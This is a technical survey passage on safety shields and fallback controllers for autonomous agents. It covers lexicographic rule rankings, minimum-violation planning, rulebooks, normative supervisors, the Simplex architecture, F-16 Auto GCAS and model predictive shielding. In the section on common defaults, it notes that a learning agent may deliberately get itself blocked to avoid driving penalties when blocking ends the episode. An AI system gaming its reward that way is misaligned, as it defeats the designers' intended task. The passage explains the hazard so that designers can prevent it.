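To find such a strategy for two properties, a program first solves the game for property 1, which gives W₁ and the most permissive shield 1. It then deletes every state outside W₁ and every action that shield 1 forbids, and solves the game for property 2 in what remains. The winning region of this second game is W₁₂.

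From a state in Y, the agent has a strategy that uses only actions shield 1 allows, so the play stays in W₁ and property 1 holds. The strategy also wins the second game, so property 2 holds too, and the state is in W₁₂. Conversely, from a state in W₁₂ the agent can always choose an action whose successors all lie in W₁₂. Since W₁₂ is part of W₁, shield 1 allows these actions. The strategy is therefore still available after the deletion and enforces property 2 in the smaller game, so the state is in Y.

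The definition of W₁₂ doesn't include an order, so solving for property 2 first gives the same region. In the driving example, the game that shield 1 leaves contains s, m, c and b, with *brake* as the only action in c. Solving this game for property 2 removes b, then c, then m, which also removes the action *short* in s. If we solve for property 2 first, the remaining game contains f instead of b, and the only action in c is *drive on* instead of *brake*. Both computations leave the car with only the action *long* in s.

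The order of the two properties matters only in the conflict region, where the agent can guarantee either property but not both, and the ranking determines which one it keeps. From a state outside W₁ or outside W₂, the agent can guarantee at most one of the properties, and if it can guarantee one, it does so under either ranking. In the driving example, the designer therefore needs a ranking only for a car that starts in m or c.

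For more than two properties and a given initial state, the program goes down the priority list and keeps each property if the initial state lies in the joint winning region of that property and all those kept so far. This is the priority filter's rule with joint winning regions in place of action sets. The program must solve one game per property, and if all the properties are compatible, the last game can be as large as the joint game.

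### What "best" means for a lost property

The yes-or-no comparison is too coarse in m. Every strategy that keeps property 1 from m scores 0 on property 2, including one that drives through the tunnel again after each lucky passage. A sensible strategy would take the long road as soon as the car got back to s. To rank that strategy higher from m, the designer needs a finer measure of how well a strategy does on a property it can't guarantee.

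The obvious measures can conflict. Suppose a car must stay in its lane, but a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and the car has three ways past it.

| Manoeuvre | Probability of staying in lane | Earliest departure | Expected time outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass at once | 0 | now | 2 s |
| wait, then pass slowly | 0 | after 10 s | 6 s |
| squeeze through, which works half the time and otherwise takes 8 s in the other lane | 0.5 | now | 4 s |

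Squeezing through has the highest probability of keeping the property, waiting delays the violation longest, and passing at once has the least total violation. Maximizing delay makes sense if help may arrive in the meantime. The delay is also easy to compute, because from a state that the fixed-point computation removes in round i, the agent can hold off a violation for at most i − 1 steps. Minimizing total violation suits rules that a vehicle can break briefly and then obey again. For collisions, the designer would have to measure something like impact speed instead, because a collision in the driving example lasts forever.

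It is not obvious how to measure even one trajectory's violation of one rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares two overtaking maneuvers that cross the lane boundary by the same distance, although only one returns to the lane. The usual measure, the largest deviation, rates them equal. Measuring only the duration ignores the size of the deviation, so Halder, Kiltz and colleagues add the two measures with an adjustable weight.

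### Stochastic games with ranked objectives

The theory is most developed for probabilities. In *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020) study games with an agent, an opponent and random moves. Each objective is to reach or avoid a set of states. The lexicographic value of a state is the best list of probabilities of meeting the objectives that the agent can ensure against every opponent, where later entries matter only when the earlier ones are tied.

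In the driving example with property 1 first, the values are (1, 1) in s, (1, 0.9) in m and (1, 0) in c. From s, *long* has the value (1, 1) and *short* has (1, 0.9), so the car takes the long road, even after it has been lucky in the tunnel. In the earlier variant where the car in c can brake hard or gently, the lexicographic strategy picks gentle braking, which is less risky, while the priority filter allows both.

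When all the objectives are safety properties, the procedure resembles the one for yes-or-no properties. The program computes the highest probability for the first objective, deletes all actions that fall short of it, and continues with the second. This fails when one of the objectives is a reachability property. Suppose a car's first objective is to cross a junction and its second is to avoid being scratched. Waiting leaves the probability of crossing later at 1, so the program doesn't delete it. Waiting forever is then the best way to avoid scratches, so the car never crosses. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring the play to reach, with probability 1, a state in which the car has crossed or can no longer do so. The program ranks such states by the chance of avoiding scratches afterwards.

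The resulting strategies also cover what happens after a violation. They track which safety properties have failed and which targets the play has reached, and continue with the best strategy for the remaining objectives. One bit of memory per objective is enough, but with n objectives there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to solve.

Ranking the objectives makes the theory easier. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that lexicographic games are determined, meaning the value is the same whichever player has to commit to a strategy first. Stochastic games with several unranked objectives may not be determined. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) shows that they are if every reachability and safety objective in a list must succeed with probability 1, and that deciding who wins such a game is PSPACE-complete. Determinacy can fail when the requirement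 uses both "and" and "or" to combine objectives that must succeed with probability 1 with others that need only a positive probability.

In the experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues, ranking the objectives moderately increased computation time. In one test, a robot's first objective was to save a panicking person in a burning building, and its second was to avoid damage to itself. The largest version had 400,000 states and took 548 seconds to solve, compared with 435 seconds for solving the two objectives separately. Solving for the first objective reduced the average number of actions per state from 2.52 to 1.01, so the second had almost no influence on what the robot did. A lower-ranked objective matters only where there is a tie, and exact ties between probabilities are rare in a model like this.

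### Minimum-violation planning

Robotics researchers reached similar ideas from motion planning. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a path that fulfils as many high-priority tasks as possible when no path fulfils the whole mission. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) plans for a vehicle that can reach its goal only by breaking some safety rules, and chooses which rules to break so as to minimise a "level of unsafety". In a demonstration, a driverless golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane, although staying in the oncoming lane would have been shorter.

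Halder and colleagues plan this way only when the ordinary planner fails to find a trajectory that satisfies every rule. They divide the degree to which each rule is violated into numbered intervals, with 0 for no violation. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane.

| Trajectory | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Lane departure (0–3) | Score |
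|---|---|---|---|---|
| overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| overtakes, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| overtakes with the most progress, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| stays in the lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is a weighted sum with weights 32, 4 and 1. It reproduces the strict order exactly, because the lower rules together can contribute at most 6 · 4 + 3 = 27, which is less than the 32 for a single collision. An ordinary single-objective solver can therefore find the best plan. The plan covers a whole trajectory, so a violation near its end still counts against it. But the vehicle model is deterministic and the horizon is finite, so the best plan, unlike a winning strategy in a game, carries no guarantee against a hostile environment.

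### Rulebooks

A complete ranking can require decisions that nobody is prepared to make. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), from the self-driving car company nuTonomy, allows partial rankings. In a rulebook, one rule can rank above another, equal it in rank, or be incomparable to it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives property safety and animal safety as an example of incomparable rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher rank.

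In the driving example, a designer might rank both collision rules above travel time but leave them incomparable with each other. The long road is then better than the tunnel despite taking longer, because a strategy that uses the tunnel can't guarantee both collision rules. The designer gets the joint shield's choice in s without having to say which collision is worse. In c, however, neither action is better, so the rulebook leaves the choice open. Halder and colleagues call this a weakness of rulebooks, since a planner with several incomparable solutions still has to select one.

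### The normative supervisor

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a "normative supervisor" for learning agents, which works much like a masking shield. At every step, it translates the current state and a set of norms into a logic of obligations whose rules can have exceptions. A theorem prover then determines which actions comply, and the agent chooses among those. If none comply, a "lesser evil" component scores each action by how much of the set of norms it violates, and the agent may choose only among the actions that violate the least.

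Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) built another version with a solver for logic programs in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. Each norm has a level and a weight. The solver minimises the total weight of the violated norms at the highest level first, then at the next level, so norms can be traded off by weight within a level but not between levels.

They tested it on Pac-Man, a maze game in which eating frightened ghosts earns points. "Vegan" norms forbid eating either ghost, and "vegetarian" norms forbid only the blue one. The agent trained on 250 games, and each supervisor then controlled it for 1,000.

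| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | original | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| vegan | Hatschka and colleagues | 91.2% | 1,217 | 13 | 18 |
| vegetarian | original | 94.0% | 1,414 | 10 | 790 |
| vegetarian | Hatschka and colleagues | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1 | 788 |

With the vegetarian norms, the new supervisor prevented nine violations and the agent lost about 34 more games. Hatschka and colleagues think the agent probably lost some games because it would rather lose than eat a ghost, as a strict order requires.

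The remaining violations occur when Pac-Man gets caught between two frightened ghosts and every move may lead to eating one. Both supervisors check only the next move, so they act like a priority filter with a better rule for blocked states. Given the two norms of the driving example, either supervisor would let the car take the tunnel. Neufeld also uses the supervisor during training, where it penalizes forbidden actions instead of blocking them. The agent can then learn to avoid moves that lead into a trap, but it also has to learn to follow the norms, because the supervisor no longer enforces them.

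### Slack weights in continuous filters

In a continuous safety filter, the usual remedy for an infeasible program is to add a slack variable to each constraint. It measures how far the chosen input violates the constraint, and the filter pays a penalty for it. For the car between the stopped car and the truck after one second, the constraints were u ≤ −2 and u ≥ 2. If the proposed acceleration is 0, the relaxed program is

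minimise u² + w₁s₁² + w₂s₂² subject to u ≤ −2 + s₁, u ≥ 2 − s₂ and s₁, s₂ ≥ 0.

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = 2(w₂ − w₁)/(1 + w₁ + w₂). If the front constraint has strict priority, u should be −2.

| w₁ | w₂ | Acceleration | Front violation | Rear violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | −1.94 | 0.06 | 3.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −1.994 | 0.006 | 3.994 |
| strict order | | −2 | 0 | 4 |

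The front violation equals (2 + 4w₂)/(1 + w₁ + w₂), which is positive for all finite weights, though large weights can make it small.

A penalty of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, without the squares, does better. It gives exactly −2 whenever w₁ ≥ w₂ + 4, so weights of 10 and 1 are enough here. But weights that work in one situation may fail in another. If ten lower-ranked constraints, each with weight 1, all require u ≥ 2, the filter returns 0 and violates the front constraint by 2. Multiplying both sides of the single rear constraint by 10, as a change of units might, has the same effect.

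For continuous costs, no numerical score can reproduce a lexicographic order. Suppose a function h did so for all pairs of costs (x, y). For each x, h(x, 0) would be smaller than h(x, 1), and for x < x′, h(x, 1) would be smaller than h(x′, 0). The intervals from h(x, 0) to h(x, 1) would therefore not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers x than rational numbers. The bit-based weights of Halder and colleagues avoid this problem only because their costs take finitely many values.

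Hierarchical relaxation avoids weights by solving several programs in turn. The first minimises the violation of the top constraint. The second minimises the next violation while holding the first at its minimum, and so on. The last program picks the input closest to the proposed one. For the car, the first program leaves accelerations from −8 to −2, and the second selects −2. Halder and colleagues point out that each level adds constraints and another problem to solve, which takes a lot of computation when the cost functions are complicated. The method also ranks only the inputs available at the current instant, so one second earlier, when every constraint was satisfiable, it would not have changed the car's acceleration.

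Slack variables can also spread a violation over many constraints when dropping one would have been enough. With the constraints u ≤ −1, u ≥ 1 and u ≥ 1.2, the input with the smallest sum of squared violations is 0.4, which violates all three. Dropping the first constraint lets the filter satisfy the other two. *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets out to remove this drawback.

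Rousseas and colleagues divide the constraints into hard ones, which they assume are always compatible, and soft ones, which the controller may disregard entirely. Finding the largest compatible set is NP-hard, so they use Farkas' lemma to derive a linear program that estimates how much each constraint contributes to the conflict. Two algorithms use these estimates to decide which soft constraints to drop at each moment. In their simulations, the algorithms performed about as well as existing methods with less computation.

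Keeping as many constraints as possible differs from respecting a ranking. In the earlier example with four shields, following a strict order satisfies only two of them, while the largest compatible set has three.

### How much may a small gain cost?

Under a strict order, any gain in a higher property, however small, outweighs any loss in a lower one. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with the cost pairs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The strict order ranks the first pair above the second, although its cost is only 0.001 lower on the higher property and 98 higher on the lower one.

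The same can happen in the driving example. Suppose the long road carried a one-in-a-million risk of a front collision per trip, and the designer compares single trips by property 1 first. The tunnel has no such risk if the car always brakes in c. Under the strict order, the car therefore takes the tunnel, with a 10 per cent risk of a rear collision, to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a front collision. The objection does not apply to yes-or-no properties in W₁₂, where the agent gives up nothing. It becomes serious when costs or probabilities vary continuously, because exact ties are then rare.

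One response is to set a threshold and treat every value beyond it as good enough. If a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding a front collision counts as fully satisfying property 1, both roads tie on that property and the car takes the long one. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, one of the methods Neufeld tests, applies this during training by capping each objective's value before comparing it.

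A lexicographic rule that ignores differences smaller than some tolerance δ can make pairwise comparisons run in a circle. For example, suppose three plans have costs A = (0, 3), B = (0.6, 2) and C = (1.2, 1), and the tolerance on the first cost is 1. B beats A and C beats B on the second cost, but A beats C on the first. A program can avoid the circle by keeping every plan within δ of the best first cost and choosing the one with the lowest second cost, which is B. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) compares a "δ-lexicographic" selection rule with the plain one for simulated taxis.

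Halder and colleagues use fixed intervals, which also rule out circular preferences because every plan gets one definite score. They note that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h may be practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 is not. But the boundaries between intervals are arbitrary, and two nearly equal costs can fall on opposite sides of one. In a test with eight ranked requirements and five intervals for each, the plan violated the second requirement more than the strict optimum did, which let it satisfy the third requirement, as the strict optimum could not. Halder and colleagues count this as an approximation error that finer intervals reduce, though someone who finds the strict order too harsh might welcome it.

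The other reply is to group the rules. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) arranges safety rules in a hierarchy of classes and gives each rule a weight. Rules in the same class can then trade off against each other, while the order between classes stays strict. If both collisions are in one class and have equal weights, a 10 per cent risk of one outweighs a one-in-a-million risk of the other, so the car takes the long road however much time it loses.

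Grouping moves the problem to the boundary between classes. If avoiding collisions ranks strictly above arriving and every trip carries some risk of collision, the best strategy is to stay parked. The designer can prevent this by setting a threshold for the collision class, but then has to state how much risk per trip is acceptable.

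## Fallback actions and backup controllers

A ranking determines which property to give up when shields conflict. The designer can avoid giving one up if the agent always has an action that every shield allows, and a fallback action can serve this purpose. The agent takes the fallback only when the shields block its normal choice. This action often begins a longer manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, which a backup controller carries out.

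### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have used backup controllers for decades. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simplex architecture, which runs two controllers in parallel. The high-performance controller may contain parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. The high-assurance controller is conservative and carefully built. The designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the high-assurance controller can always keep the system safe. A monitor switches to this controller when the system reaches the edge of the region. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its main controller is complex, and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

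Run-time assurance is the general name for such designs. Hobbs and colleagues give two algorithms for deciding when to switch, and both start by predicting the next state under the proposed input. The region-based algorithm accepts the input if that state lies in a safe region computed in advance. The simulation-based algorithm simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It accepts the input if the manoeuvre stays within the safety limits and ends in a backup set, where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, the backup set may contain all the safe places where it can stand still. Such a small set is easy to find, but reaching it may require a longer simulation, which is more sensitive to errors in the model.

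Model predictive shielding applies the simulation-based method to learned policies. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 metres away and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. The learned policy always proposes holding that speed, and the shield checks the proposal every half-second. At the first check, the shield accepts because the car would be 30 metres from the obstacle half a second later and could still stop. At the second check, the car would end up only 20 metres away, too close to stop, so the shield brakes at once and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

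*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) proves that this method keeps the system safe. A state is recoverable if the backup manoeuvre works from there. Accepted actions and backup steps both lead from one recoverable state to another, so the system never leaves the recoverable states. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) describes a backup in which a recovery policy steers the system to an equilibrium point and a feedback controller then keeps it nearby.

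### When one backup removes every conflict

Let β be a backup policy that assigns one action β(s) to every state s. Let R be a set of states that satisfy all the properties, with T(s, β(s)) ⊆ R for every s in R. An agent that starts in R and follows β therefore always satisfies all the properties. Suppose also that in every state s of R, each shield allows β(s) and allows only actions whose successors are all in R. Then an agent that starts in R and obeys all the shields never reaches a blocked state.

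To prove this, take any state s in R. Every shield allows β(s), so the intersection of the shields contains at least that action. Whichever common action the agent takes, every possible next state is in R, so the same argument applies there. The agent also never violates a property, because every state in R satisfies all of them.

Both conditions matter. In the driving example, R = {s}, and always choosing *long* there preserves both properties. Both most permissive shields allow *long* in s, but they also allow *short*, which leads out of R and towards the clash in c.

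Once the designers of the separate shields agree on β, each team can build its shield without knowing the other properties or computing R jointly. Let Rᵢ be the set of states from which β keeps property i satisfied forever, and let shield i allow every action whose successors all lie in Rᵢ. In a state s that belongs to every Rᵢ, all the shields allow β(s), and any action they all allow leads to another such state. The proof therefore holds with R as the intersection of the sets Rᵢ. The teams can't use the winning regions W₁ and W₂ in the same way, because those regions can depend on different strategies.

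Suppose the two teams in the driving example agree that the backup policy chooses *long* in s, *enter* in m and *brake* in c. This policy keeps property 1 from s, m, c and b, but property 2 only from s and f. The new shield 2 therefore forbids *short* in s, and the car stays on the long road, as it would under the joint shield. If each team chooses its own backup, shield 1 can rely on *brake* in c and shield 2 on *drive on*. Both shields then let the car into the tunnel, and they clash again. On aircraft, separate recovery controllers can clash in the same way, which is why EVAA needs an arbitration rule.

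A shared backup cannot protect more states than the joint shield, since R always lies inside the joint winning region W₁₂. But a program can check the backup by simulating one policy, without solving the joint game.

Continuous safety filters can use a shared backup too. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method called backup control barrier functions. At each instant, the filter predicts the backup manoeuvre from the current state and applies the barrier inequality to the safety margin at every later moment of the manoeuvre. If the system follows the backup, it stays on the predicted path, so the margin predicted for each later moment does not change and the inequality holds. A further inequality for the end of the manoeuvre holds if the designer chooses α to suit the backup set. The backup input then satisfies the constraints of every property at once,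 so the quadratic program has a solution. No such backup exists for the car trapped between the truck and the stopped car, because a collision is certain.

### Pulling over in the driving example

Suppose the tunnel has a hard shoulder and the car can choose *pull over* in c. This takes it to a new state p, where it is parked safely and its only action is *stay*. The separate winning regions are now W₁ = {s, m, c, p, b} and W₂ = {s, m, c, p, f}.

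| State | Shield 1 | Shield 2 | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | long, short | long, short | long, short |
| m | enter | enter | enter |
| c | brake, pull over | drive on, pull over | pull over |
| p | stay | stay | stay |

The joint computation removes b and f in its first round. Every remaining state has an action that keeps the system within the remaining set, so the next round removes nothing and W₁₂ = {s, m, c, p}. This equals W₁ ∩ W₂, so the conflict region is empty and the designer can intersect the two shields. The result depends on the shoulder being free. If the car might find it occupied and be hit by the truck, shield 2 would forbid *pull over* and c would be blocked again.

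The car now avoids both collisions, but it may stop making trips. Each trip through the tunnel has a 10 per cent chance of ending in p. If parking is permanent, an agent that always chooses *short* completes nine trips on average before it stops for good. Neither shield prevents this, because a parked car satisfies both properties forever. An agent on the long road could continue indefinitely, but it will choose *long* only if its rewards make later trips valuable enough.

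Parking matters less if the car can rejoin the road when the danger has passed. With the earlier travel times, the tunnel is then faster on average if a trip interrupted by parking takes less than 90 minutes more than the long road.

Without a hard shoulder, the only actions available in c are again *brake* and *drive on*. The designer can still declare one of them the fallback, so that the software never receives an empty mask. But this only determines which property the car loses, just as a fixed priority order would.

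### Common defaults and their hazards

Software often has a default action for when nothing else is permitted. Whether that action is safe depends on the state in which it starts.

Stopping works for a car with enough room around it or for a drone that can hover. On a highway, stopping may cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on a highway without an obstacle "clearly unacceptable". The stopped car in c could be a vehicle that had used this fallback. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe loiter circles for such aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft, which the vehicle can repeat indefinitely.

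Doing nothing usually means setting the input to zero, and the effect depends on what the input controls. If it controls a robot's velocity, the robot stops. If it controls a car's acceleration, the car keeps its speed, and at 20 m/s it hits a wall 40 metres away in two seconds. Zero thrust is a good fallback for a spacecraft already in a safe orbit.

Handing over to a human assumes that someone is ready to take control. Jackson and colleagues warn of the vigilance decrement, the loss of attention from watching a system for a long time. If a driver needs five seconds to react, a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in that time. Another backup has to keep the car safe over that distance, so a handover cannot be the only fallback.

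Ending the episode is common in simulated training, where the program can reset the world, but a real vehicle can't be reset. Ending the episode can also train the agent to get itself blocked on purpose. Suppose the agent loses one point for every minute of driving, and a blocked state ends the episode with no further penalty. With ten trips of 30 minutes still to go, an agent that gets itself blocked avoids losing up to 300 points. The designer has to make the penalty for ending the episode larger than the penalties the agent would avoid.

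Even a good default does harm if the monitor triggers it at the wrong time. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be sensitive, so that it prevents avoidable accidents, and tolerant, so that it intervenes only when necessary. A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive but not tolerant. Achieving both requires sophisticated perception software, for instance to tell snowflakes from obstacles in laser readings, and such software is hard to verify. They propose instead that the main controller select signed sensor readings as evidence that its action is safe, and that a much simpler monitor check this evidence.

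### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that keeps F-16s from hitting the ground, uses a single simple fallback. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5g. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) explains that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It continually predicts the path of the recovery manoeuvre and takes control when that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain.

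In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The developers used the pilots' responses to decide how long the system should wait before acting, and set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less time than this is left to start a recovery that avoids the ground, an attentive pilot would already have acted, so an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance.

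In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9g, so handing control to him would have been useless. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over around the third call and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Such accidents used to be frequent. DefenceTalk, a military news site, quotes a count of 34 US Air Force F-16s flown into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to this type of accident and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations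 helped to develop the system, and their totals include only successes. Even so, the rescues are strong evidence that a fixed manoeuvre can work in service.

The same manoeuvre can be dangerous if the system's estimate of the aircraft's situation is wrong. A faulty navigation unit might cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system therefore checks its components and their data for failures. If it finds one, its fallback is to do nothing and leave the pilot in control.

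### What a single backup costs

A single backup can make a shield much stricter than the joint shield. Abate and Coogan (2020), in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, note that designers usually ignore performance when they build a backup controller, and that the region in which it is known to be safe may be too small for the task. The backup's manoeuvre also affects which states the shield allows. If the only backup is braking, a shield rejects every state in which the car could no longer stop in time, even if it could easily steer around the obstacle.

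Kim and colleagues attribute part of this strictness to judging a proposed action by the backup that would follow it, even if the normal policy would remain safe on its own. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a railway crossing that lies 30 to 42 metres ahead. It may drive across the crossing but must never stop on it. If it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes, it stops 35 metres ahead, on the crossing. Model predictive shielding checks only this possibility, so it makes the car brake immediately.

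A method called gatekeeper also checks later switching times. If the car holds its speed for a full second and then brakes, it stops 45 metres ahead, beyond the crossing. Gatekeeper therefore lets the car continue and keeps this plan as its guarantee of safety. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the normal policy unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. However, gatekeeper has to look further ahead, and its benefit depends on how far it looks.

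Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also let the system leave the region where the backup is known to work. Before each step, the main controller must supply a sequence of inputs that safely leads back. If it fails, the system follows the last verified sequence and then runs the backup controller forever. This preserves safety, but like permanent parking, it can end the task after a single failure.

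Adding more manoeuvres also makes a shield less strict. Hobbs and colleagues mention that the F-16's system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. The shields must then use the same manoeuvre as well as the same list. If one shield accepts a state because turning left avoids the terrain, and another accepts it because turning right avoids an aircraft, it is possible that neither turn avoids both. A program has to check each manoeuvre against all the properties and accept the state only if at least one manoeuvre passes every check.

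### Learning with frequent fallbacks

Frequent fallbacks can keep an agent from learning its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose policy proposes driving into an obstacle. The backup halts the robot, although it could have driven around the obstacle.

They measure this loss as recovery regret. Whenever the backup takes over, they compare the best return available from that state with the return from one backup action followed by optimal behaviour. The regret is the average difference over all states the agent visits, counting zero where the backup is not used. If the backup takes over in 5 per cent of these states and lowers the return by 10 points each time, the regret is 0.5.

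Their method still uses the halting policy to test which states are recoverable, but a planner normally chooses the action. The planner looks a few steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states, estimating later rewards from what the agent has learned so far. If it finds no such sequence, the agent uses the ordinary backup. During training, the agent also receives a large penalty whenever an action it proposes would have triggered a recovery.

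In tests on 13 benchmarks, the new method intervened 76 per cent less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and achieved 29 per cent higher returns. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the regret falls exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but the computation grows exponentially too. Their model is deterministic, so the safety guarantee does not cover random disturbances.

If the agent has to learn the model too, the backup becomes less certain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, and guarantees recovery only with high probability. Checking the backup at every step takes most of the training time. A shorter simulation needs less computation but gives the backup less time to reach the safe region, so the shield may intervene more often.

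Another approach is to relax the constraints so that the shield rarely runs out of solutions. Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Navigation Tasks*, study a shield that plans a robot's path several steps ahead. When the shield enforces strict minimum distances to several obstacles, it often finds no path. They replace these limits with penalties for coming close, and a second learning agent adjusts the penalty weights while the robot moves. In simulation, the robot reached more goals than with conventional shields and collided less often than with methods that learn the constraints during training. But the shield no longer rules out collisions, because the robot can move closer to one obstacle to stay farther from another.
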